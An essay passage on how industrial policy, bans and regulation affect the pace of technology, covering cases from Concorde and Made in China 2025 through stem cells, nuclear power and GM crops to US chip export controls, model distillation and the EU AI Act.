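Concorde worked as its engineers intended, but only 14 aircraft entered commercial service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France. The two countries agreed in 1962 to develop it together, with an estimated cost of £150 million to £170 million and no provision for either to withdraw. It eventually cost more than £1 billion. Other airlines dropped their options to buy it in the 1970s because of its fuel consumption, its noise and the prospect of bans on supersonic flight over land.

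Both projects depended more on a single design than solar power did. The German law paid for electricity from any kind of panel, so manufacturers could try many approaches and buyers could choose the cheapest. Solar panels are also small, so manufacturers can make millions of them and learn from each batch. They could also be sold for use in satellites and calculators long before they could compete with power stations. Concorde had no similar small market to start in, and each new version would have needed years of work and another large sum from the same two governments.

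Results also depend on how much a government already knows about what to build. From 1976 to 1980, Japan ran an earlier computing project in which five rival companies shared research on making denser chips. By the mid-1980s, Japanese firms led the world in memory chips. The project's planners had a clear target because American companies had shown what was possible and customers were already buying it, whereas the planners of the fifth-generation project had to guess what computers should become.

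These explanations come from a few cases whose outcomes are already known. Even solar power looked like a poor investment for decades, and a historian writing in 1990 could have listed it alongside Concorde as a failure.

### Made in China 2025

The largest recent strategy, Made in China 2025, combined both kinds of aim. The Chinese government published it in 2015 as a plan to upgrade ten groups of industries, including ships, aircraft, robots and electric cars. One target was for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025.

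The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China reviewed the results in April 2025. It concluded that China had achieved technological dominance in shipbuilding, high-speed rail and electric cars, but had fallen short in aerospace, high-end robots and manufacturing output growth. Around the plan's end date, the position was roughly as follows.

| Industry | Position around 2025 | Relation to the frontier |
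|---|---|---|
| Electric cars and batteries | Most of the world's production | At the frontier |
| High-speed rail | By far the largest network, with Chinese-made trains | At the frontier, after years of licensing foreign designs |
| Ships | More than half of world output | Ahead in volume, but with strong Korean competition in complex ships |
| Industrial robots | Chinese makers sell over half of the robots installed in China | Catching up, with foreign firms ahead at the high end |
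| Airliners | The C919 has carried passengers since 2023, with imported engines | Behind |
| Computer chips | Far below the 70% goal | Behind in the most advanced chips |

This list can't show how much the plan contributed. The government had been supporting electric cars since 2009, six years before it published the plan. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimates that this support totaled about $230 billion through 2023. Companies such as BYD might have succeeded with less, and they also benefited because foreign carmakers were slow to give up petrol engines.

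Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li tried to isolate the plan's effect in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (2022), using data on publicly listed companies. They found little statistical evidence that the plan had raised productivity, patenting or profits. Their data cover only the early years, though, and research can take a decade to produce benefits. Listed companies are also a poor sample if the best results came from new firms.

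China did best where a new technology made old skills less valuable, as batteries did with skill in making petrol engines, or where foreign companies had been willing to license what they knew. It did worst in airliners and advanced chips, which depend on thousands of specialised suppliers and on experience that takes decades to build. American export controls also held back its progress in chips. Money evidently can't buy that experience quickly, although several industries in the lower half of the table were closer to the frontier in 2025 than in 2015.

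### Catching up is a different task

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used records of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries to measure how long countries took to adopt new technologies. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags were much shorter for recent inventions, such as personal computers and mobile phones, than for steamships. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

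A simple calculation shows what a government could gain by shortening the lag. If technology at the frontier improves at a rate g and a country is L years behind, its level compared with the frontier is

e^(−gL).

If g is 1.5% a year and the lag is 45 years, the country's productivity is 51% of the frontier level. Cutting the lag to 35 years would raise that to 59%, making the country about 16% more productive. That is roughly four times the gain from doubling America's civilian research capital. The gain happens only once, because after the lag stops shrinking, the country grows at the same rate as the frontier. This explains how a national strategy can produce very fast growth for a generation without showing that governments can speed up the frontier.

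The calculation leaves out how intensively people use a technology after adopting it. For example, a country with a few thousand computers has adopted the computer but gained little from it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries have been adopting new technologies sooner and sooner but have fallen further behind in how widely they use them.

Research at the frontier can help countries behind it more than the country that pays for the research. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) applied the method of Fieldhouse and Mertens to productivity in 69 other economies between 1980 and 2019. An increase in U.S. research funding worth 1% of the federal research capital stock raised productivity abroad by about 1% after 12 years. This effect is surprisingly large for such a small sum, partly because one increase in funding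 tends to be followed by others.

The gain peaked at about 1.8% in countries outside the OECD, and it lasted. Inside the OECD it peaked at 0.7% and then disappeared. Countries that did little research of their own gained most, so their gains can't have come mainly from their own scientists studying American papers. De Souza and colleagues suggest that these countries imported better machines and medicines, and that some could skip a stage, as many did by adopting mobile phones without building a full landline network. The researchers estimate that the United States captures at most about half of the benefits of its civilian research, so a government that cares only about its own citizens will fund too little of it.

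In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues instead that national power depends on how thoroughly a country spreads technologies with many uses, such as machine tools, electricity and computers. Germany led in chemicals, the glamorous new industry of the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook its rivals because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and used machine tools throughout its factories. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not become the leading economy, while American firms used computers in almost every industry.

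On this view, a government that wants to benefit from a new technology should spend less on national champions and more on technical colleges. Ding has also argued that China is better at inventing than at spreading what it invents. Chinese factories are a partial exception, since they now install more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

Ding's argument rests on only three industrial revolutions, and the United States had other advantages in two of them, including a far larger home market than Germany or Japan. His argument is also about which country gets ahead, and that can change while the technological frontier moves at the same speed. But wide use can eventually speed up the frontier too. Rooftop installations in Germany and manufacturing in China probably did this for solar panels, which neither country had invented.

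## Whether bans and regulation slow technology down

A ban removes a technology's local market, so companies lose sales, investors have less reason to fund research, and manufacturers stop gaining experience. How much this slows progress worldwide depends on what the people affected do next and what other countries allow. The technology may arrive later (delay). Researchers may continue the work in another country (relocation) or switch to a different technology (redirection). Or nobody anywhere may do the work while the restriction lasts (prevention).

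Even a ban in a large market may delay the frontier only a little. Suppose a product's cost falls at a rate of 10% a year while its cumulative production grows at 30%, and production causes the whole fall, as in Wright's law. Now a country with a quarter of the world market bans the product, and buyers elsewhere carry on as before. Cumulative production eventually settles at 75% of what it would have been. With b at one third, the cost is then higher by a factor of

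0.75^(−1/3) ≈ 1.10.

The rest of the world therefore reaches each price about a year later than it would have without the ban, but the cost keeps falling at the same rate as before. The ban would set progress back more if the country also did most of the world's research on the product and its researchers stopped working on it.

### The American limit on stem cell funding

In 1998 a team at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed, but did not restrict private or state funding.

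In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) compared embryonic stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that dates from about the same time and was not affected by the policy. They counted later papers that cited the founding papers in each field. Relative to research abroad and to the pattern in RNA interference, American follow-on research on embryonic stem cells was 51% lower in 2001, 59% lower in 2002–2003 and 29% lower in 2004–2007. By 2007, the gap was too small to detect. Papers usually appear at least six months after the work begins, so much of the fall in 2001 probably came from uncertainty about what the new president would do.

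Researchers at the top 25 universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere did not. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. American papers with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards. Furman and colleagues found no clear change in the field's output worldwide, so their study is better evidence about where the work happened than about how fast the field advanced.

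Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall decline even within the country. Americans contributed to 34% of the world's papers on embryonic stem cells between 1999 and 2010, the same share as for RNA interference. The two studies are compatible because, by the second study's count, only 42 papers appeared in the first five years, so even a steep early fall would hardly show in a total of 1,847. After that, some states funded the field, spending $250 million in 2007 alone, and the work became concentrated in those states, above all California.

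Stricter laws had a clearer effect. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, that constrained embryonic stem cell research itself, usually by making it illegal. Those countries contributed to 25% of papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells.

Some researchers also looked for a substitute for embryonic cells. In 2006 the Japanese researcher Shinya Yamanaka reprogrammed ordinary mouse cells to behave like embryonic ones, partly to avoid using embryos. Nobody knows how much later this would have happened if using embryos had been uncontroversial.

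President Barack Obama lifted the 2001 limit in 2009, but federal money still can't pay for deriving new lines from embryos. In January 2026, NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, stopped reviewing new lines while it considered whether other cells could replace them (NIH, 2026). Researchers can still use the 503 lines it had already approved. The International Society for Stem Cell Research warned that the pause could stall research, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026). But NIH had approved the last new line in December 2023 and was already moving its money towards reprogrammed cells.

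### Supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over the country. According to *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026), the FAA acted because surveys had shown public concern about noise. The ban ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which a supersonic airliner would need in order to sell in large numbers.

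Supersonic airliners faced other obstacles besides the 1973 ban on flying them over land. Congress had stopped paying for an American one in 1971. The Soviet Union let its Tupolev Tu-144 fly over land, but the plane made only 55 scheduled passenger flights before Aeroflot withdrew it in 1978. High fuel consumption would have been a problem for any airline. So the ban probably caused some delay, but how much is unknown.

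The form of the rule may have mattered as much as its strictness. In *Make America Boom Again* (2016), Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond argued for replacing the speed limit with a noise limit. Under a speed limit, a manufacturer that invents a quieter aircraft still can't fly it over land, so it has little reason to pay for the research. A noise limit would protect people on the ground while allowing aircraft that are quiet enough, which would give manufacturers a reason to develop them.

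The government is now moving to such a standard. President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban in June 2025, and in June 2026 the agency proposed a rule based on noise. It has until mid-2027 to complete the standards (Daleo, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*, 2026). The House of Representatives has also passed a bill to end the ban (Tech Times, *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban*, 2026). Meanwhile, NASA is testing the X-59, an aircraft designed to produce a quiet "sonic thump" instead of a boom (Rowe, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*, 2026). The speed limit had made this research unattractive to companies, and public money paid for it.

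### What made reactors expensive

Governments can slow a technology without banning it if their rules make it too expensive. Nuclear power is the usual example. Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared construction costs in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), adjusting for inflation and leaving out interest. In the United States, reactors that were unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cost nearly three times as much per kilowatt, at the median, as earlier ones. Costs rose much more slowly in France, and in South Korea they fell by about half between the first reactors of the 1970s and those begun in the 2000s.

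All three countries regulate reactor safety, so regulation alone doesn't make costs rise sharply. South Korea's state-owned utility built the same designs repeatedly, often at the same sites. American utilities ordered many different designs, and regulators changed the requirements during construction. Jonathan Koomey and two colleagues objected that the comparison leaves out interest, which hides much of the cost of delay, and that the South Korean figures came from the industry without an independent audit.

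*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, breaks down the cost of building American nuclear plants. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Regulation could still have contributed to the rest indirectly, since a rule that changes halfway through construction may add more to the cost of supervision and idle labour than to the cost of concrete.

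Demand was weakening too. As growth in electricity use slowed, American utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, including those ordered well before the accident. Builders then lost the chance to learn from repeated construction. Two reactors in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at a cost of more than $30 billion.

New reactors are legal in the United States, France and South Korea, and all three governments now want more of them. A US executive order of May 2025 directed the regulator to decide on applications within 18 months. In 2023 France repealed its target of cutting nuclear power's share of electricity to 50%. South Korea abandoned its phase-out in 2022 and included new large reactors in its 2025 electricity plan.

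### Modified crops in Europe

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s and resumed in 2004 under strict rules. Field trials fell by about three quarters within a few years, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

Farmers outside Europe went on to plant around 200 million hectares of genetically modified crops a year, so Europe's rules mainly moved the technology elsewhere. The rules also delayed some of it abroad. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat, partly because farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. A large importer can influence what other countries grow, though Europe did so inconsistently, since it kept importing modified soybeans for animal feed.

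The rules later applied to gene editing, which hardly existed when governments wrote them. Gene editing makes targeted changes to a plant's own DNA, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the law on genetically modified organisms. Plants altered at random with radiation or chemicals remained exempt because breeders had long used those methods.

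In June 2026, the EU relaxed its rules for some gene-edited plants. Under Regulation 2026/1388, plants with changes that conventional breeding could also have produced get a simplified procedure, while the rest stay under the stricter rules, according to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026). Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't use the simplified procedure. The regulation applies two years after it enters into force (Europe Sun, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*), so growers will have waited about ten years since the court's decision.

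The older kind of modified crop still needs EU authorisation, and since 2015 individual countries have been able to ban its cultivation. Farmers grow only one such crop commercially in the EU, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Regnault-Roger and colleagues add that the reform offers no similar route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

### Cloned and edited children

Human reproductive cloning comes closest to being a technology that has been prevented. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and companies now clone dogs and horses for paying customers. Yet thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

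Law can't be the whole explanation. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, but the United Nations' 2005 declaration against it isn't binding. The United States has no outright federal ban, although several states ban it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims authority over it.

Cloning people would also be dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 cloned eggs. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced two healthy cloned monkeys after placing embryos in 63 surrogate mothers. A doctor who tried this with people could expect many miscarriages and perhaps seriously ill babies. Few patients would want to take the risk, since most people who can't have children in the usual way have other options, such as donated eggs or sperm. Ethics, danger and weak demand all discourage human cloning, so we can't tell from this case which of them would be enough alone to prevent it.

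Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child's descendants can inherit, is a harder test of bans because more people might want it. A 2020 review by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that of 96 countries with a relevant policy, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress bars the FDA from considering applications for trials of the procedure.

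Despite the prohibition on implanting edited human embryos, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. The case shows that a small team can break the prohibition with ordinary laboratory equipment. It also shows how much professional opinion matters, because He lost his job and his colleagues' support, and no clinic openly followed him.

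For most inherited diseases, doctors can test embryos and choose an unaffected one, so few couples need gene editing to avoid passing on an illness. Parents who want to lower a child's risk of many common diseases, or to choose other traits, might form a much larger market. In 2025 the American company Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be safe. If researchers make it safe, restraint in using it will depend much more on law and on ethical objections unrelated to safety.

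### Tempting technologies that people left alone

The research group AI Impacts has looked for technologies that seemed feasible and valuable but that people pursued hesitantly or not at all. Jeffrey Heninger's 2023 case studies for the group cover nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for some of them to catch the disease. Nobody ran one for Covid-19 before the first vaccines came into use, though it might have produced results sooner. Geoengineers could cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, but even small outdoor experiments have met fierce opposition. Harvard researchers abandoned one in 2024 without releasing any particles.

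AI Impacts takes such cases as evidence that strong incentives do not guarantee that anyone will pursue a technology. Neither challenge trials nor geoengineering faced a worldwide ban. Much of the restraint came from ethics committees, public opinion and fear of blame.

The sample can't show how common restraint is, because the group specifically looked for cases of it. A technology can also be "tempting" for humanity as a whole without being tempting for anyone in a position to act. A country that cooled the planet, for example, would share the benefits with everybody and might be blamed for later droughts. Companies often have a similar problem with medicines for the poor. The group's founder, Katja Grace, points to vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. A US rule hindered trials from the 1970s until 2005. But no such vaccine had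 reached the market twenty years after the repeal, so the rule was evidently not the only obstacle. Many of the deaths occur in poor countries, where a manufacturer could expect little profit.

### Japanese guns and Ottoman printing

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) is the best-known account of a country abandoning a technology. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers for the country's civil wars. Perrin argued that after the Tokugawa family united Japan in the early seventeenth century, the warrior class gradually gave up the gun and returned to the sword.

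Historians have since found that Japan still had many guns. David Howell describes in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) how villagers used them throughout the period, mainly to protect crops from animals. The government licensed guns and controlled their manufacture but did not ban them. Guns did largely stop improving. Japan had more than two centuries of internal peace, so its rulers had little need for better weapons, and they limited contact with the countries that were developing them. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese governments bought and copied modern guns within a few years. The policy had slowed the technology in Japan but had no visible effect on the most advanced guns, which were developed elsewhere.

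The evidence for an Ottoman ban on printing is weaker still. Many books report that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Kathryn Schwartz found that this claim rests on statements by European writers and that nobody has produced the decrees. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by 1493, and Armenian and Greek printers followed.

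Even so, the first Ottoman press for Turkish books in Arabic script opened only in the 1720s, under Ibrahim Müteferrika. Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argue that sultans held printing back because it threatened the religious scholars whose support made their rule legitimate. The same sultans adopted gunpowder quickly, since it strengthened them without weakening those scholars. Other historians point to low demand for printed books, since readers valued the ones scribes produced. Orlin Sabev finds that when Müteferrika died, roughly a third of his copies were unsold. Printing might have come earlier under a government that welcomed it, but the unsold stock suggests that it would not have spread as it did in Germany.

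### Rules that discourage invention and rules that demand it

Regulation that isn't about technology can still affect invention. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labour laws that impose extra duties on companies with 50 or more employees. Because growing would bring those duties, a company just below that size has less reason to invent something that would make it grow. The share of companies that patented dropped sharply just below the threshold. When foreign demand for their products rose, companies just below the threshold increased their patenting less than others did.

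The three economists fitted a model of the whole economy to these data and estimated that the laws reduce French innovation by 5.4%. If that cut the growth of technology from 1% a year to 0.946%, productivity after fifty years would be about 2.7% lower. The loss was almost entirely in minor improvements. Companies that expect a penalty for growing may still find a radical invention worthwhile, especially if it saves labour. The evidence near the threshold is strong, but the national figure depends on the model and does not show whether workers gained more from the laws than the economy lost.

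Limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer sped up the development of substitutes. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the layer. DuPont, the largest producer, began to look for alternatives, cut back the search around 1980 when further regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which they signed in 1987. By the early 1990s carmakers were switching to a new coolant.

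DuPont's stop and restart suggest that the threat of a ban, not just scientific opportunity, drove the research. Eugenie Dugoua tested this more broadly by comparing papers and patents that mention CFC substitutes with those that mention similar chemicals. Work on the substitutes rose sharply after the treaty. Research shifted toward the substitutes, but chemists did not necessarily invent more in total. The direction of research also depends on what the rule measures. Many of the new coolants spared the ozone layer but warmed the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

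### What makes a restriction hold

| Restriction | Who could still go ahead | Main effect on technology |
|---|---|---|
| US limit on stem cell funding | Donors, states and other countries | Relocation, with a few years' delay at home |
| US ban on supersonic flight over land | Airlines over oceans and abroad | Delay of unknown length |
| US reactor rules | Utilities that could afford the cost, and other countries | Delay, together with weak demand |
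| EU rules on modified crops | Farmers elsewhere | Relocation, with delay for some export crops |
| Limits on cloning and heritable editing | Clinics willing to break the law or professional norms | Prevention of cloning and near-prevention of editing, so far |
| Tokugawa control of guns | Every foreign power | Stagnation in Japan only |
| Montreal Protocol | Almost nobody, legally | Redirection to substitutes |

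The restrictions with the widest effects applied to buyers as well as producers. The Montreal Protocol limited trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so refusing to join meant losing customers, and every country eventually joined. Fear of losing foreign customers also stopped Monsanto's wheat in a country where growing it could have been legal. The American stem cell policy, by contrast, did not restrict other funders, who replaced much of the missing money.

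For a ban to work, cheating also has to be hard to hide. Nobody can secretly run an airline or build a large power station, and CFCs leave traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted. Embryo editing is easier to hide because it takes only a small laboratory, and the world learned of He Jiankui's experiment only after the twins were born.

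Where enforcement is weak, it matters more whether the people who can do the work agree with the rule. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to get around a funding restriction most often when they disagree with its purpose, the field is exciting and other money is available. All three conditions held for stem cell research. In heritable editing, most specialists agree that nobody should attempt a pregnancy yet, so they help enforce the rule.

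Restrictions are easier to maintain when demand for a technology is weak or good substitutes exist. Refrigerator makers could give up CFCs because other refrigerants were available, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can select an unaffected embryo instead of editing one. Tokugawa Japan could go without improving its guns as long as no stronger power threatened it. None of these cases shows a worldwide restriction holding for decades against a technology that was safe, was highly profitable and had no good substitute.

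## How American, Chinese and European policies affect the pace of AI

No major government has tried a lasting ban on AI, which would be hard to maintain because companies expect large profits from AI and have no good substitute for it. The United States tries to keep the best AI chips from China, China funds its own chips and data centres, and the European Union sets conditions for selling AI models in its market.

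| Input | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Restricts exports of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China | Subsidises domestic chips and data centres | Helps pay for public AI supercomputers |
| Money | Leaves most funding to private investors | Invests through large state funds | Offers smaller public funds |
| Talent | Introduced a $100,000 fee for some skilled-worker visas in 2025 | Introduced a visa for young science graduates in 2025 | Offers grants to researchers from abroad |
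| Data | Leaves most copyright disputes to the courts | Requires developers to obtain training data lawfully | Protects personal data and requires a public summary of training data |
| Market access | Requires no federal licence to release a model | Requires developers to register public chatbots | Can restrict the sale of a model |

American companies have far more private money. Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Domestically, the US government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Neither commitment limits how fast the companies develop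 AI.

China set up a 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) chip fund in 2024 and a 60 billion yuan AI fund in 2025. Much of its policy also promotes adoption, including a 2025 plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. In November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle. That announcement alone doesn't show whether the law would slow developers.

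### From chips to models

Chip controls are the best-documented attempt to slow a country's AI development. A developer needs chips for final training runs, for experiments and for serving customers. The computing that goes into a training run is

number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time.

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of full speed, 750 of them would take almost 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, and 7,500 would take less than six weeks. A developer with few chips has to train smaller models or wait longer.

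Fewer chips also mean fewer experiments. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, a developer with nine times the R&D compute and the same labour would progress 2.7 times as fast. At that rate, Chinese developers would fall another seven or eight months behind every year. The formula describes a single company, so this estimate is rough, but the actual gap has not grown that fast.

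### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

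The strongest models that anyone can download are now mostly Chinese. Epoch AI finds that downloadable models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro matched one closed American model within 93 days but was still 11 to 12 points behind the best model on another index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

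Other reports give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) put it at 6% in June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. A percentage of a benchmark score doesn't show how long catching up would take. A lag in months can also mislead, because the same gap in points becomes a shorter lag when the leader speeds up. Epoch's four-month lag equals 8 points on the ECI. At 15 points a year, roughly Anthropic's pace before it sped up, those 8 points would have been a lag of more than six months.

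### Why the gap did not widen

Chinese developers had several ways to make up for the chips they couldn't buy, including renting them abroad. The United States has restricted shipments of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still use such chips in other countries' data centres. Some may have gone further. White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, Stan (2026) reports in The Next Web.

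Another is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. It saves the follower many of the experiments that went into the stronger model. If copying takes four months, a developer can stay about four months behind even with far fewer chips, though copying alone won't put it ahead. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, which appeared only weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June.

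American companies now try to detect and block distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The article also reports an internal estimate by DeepSeek researchers that their lag, now three to six months, could grow to nine months without distillation.

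Chinese companies can also use domestic chips, especially Huawei's. These are less powerful than Nvidia's best. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together, which uses more electricity. Chinese factories also struggle to make enough of these chips. The most advanced chip-making machines come from the Dutch company ASML, which has never had permission to sell them to China.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

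The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, has restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips overseas. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. A company can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work over several linked data centres. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

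Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Doubling the interval would mean losing half its computing power if the interval depended only on training time, or nearly four fifths if it depended on the pace of software progress in Greenblatt's formula. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would fall about six months further behind every year.

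This is a company's expectation, not a measured effect, and it assumes a complete loss of access. Moonshot could still rent below the threshold, or its suppliers could obtain licences. But The News International reports that Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

### Do the controls hold China back or help it catch up?

Chinese developers' behaviour is good evidence that the controls hurt them. They pay to rent American chips abroad, which they would hardly do if domestic ones were as good. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* predicts that losing both chips and distillation will hit Chinese developers hard.

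If Chinese models fall further behind next year, it will be difficult to tell how much of that is due to the chip rule and how much to safeguards against distillation. One of The Business Times' sources said Z.AI missed its planned November release of its flagship GLM-5.5 partly because of those safeguards, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

Some people think the controls backfire because they created a market for Chinese suppliers. Companies that would have bought from Nvidia now buy from Huawei, and the Chinese government has reinforced this by discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips. Under Wright's law, that extra production should make Chinese chips cheaper and better. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in 2025, though his company loses sales because of them.

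Scarcity may also push developers to use chips more efficiently. Z.AI says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times its size. But American companies can adopt efficient methods once somebody publishes them, and they have more chips to use them on. China also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, as Made in China 2025 shows, so the controls didn't cause all of that effort.

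American export controls on chips probably slow Chinese developers now, and they may help Chinese chip makers become serious competitors in ten years. Neither effect has yet slowed the frontier, which is American. The controls may even speed it up slightly, because when chips are scarce, American companies can buy the ones Nvidia can't sell to China.

### Building AI and using it in Europe

European policy mainly affects market access. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based. It can demand information, test a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must document their models and respect copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks,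 which its developer must assess and reduce.

The EU's AI Act has probably had little effect on building models so far. Few frontier developers are European, and the paperwork costs little compared with the billions of dollars spent on computing. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so a company could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research while Europeans waited for the finished product. The Commission would affect development more if it shut a leading model out of the European market, because the developer would lose revenue that pays for research.

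Policy's effects on when people can use AI are easier to see. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 and to EU users in July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones and blamed EU competition law. METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can handle, doubles in less than four months for recent models. At today's pace, a delay like Bard's would leave Europeans with AI that can handle tasks only about half as long as the AI available to Americans can.

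Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT is the closest thing to an experiment. On 31 March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose, so at least some Italians probably regained access.

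*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study of more than 36,000 programmers by the same economists, found that the effect depended on experience. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Investors seem to have expected the loss of ChatGPT to hurt companies. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less than those of less exposed ones.

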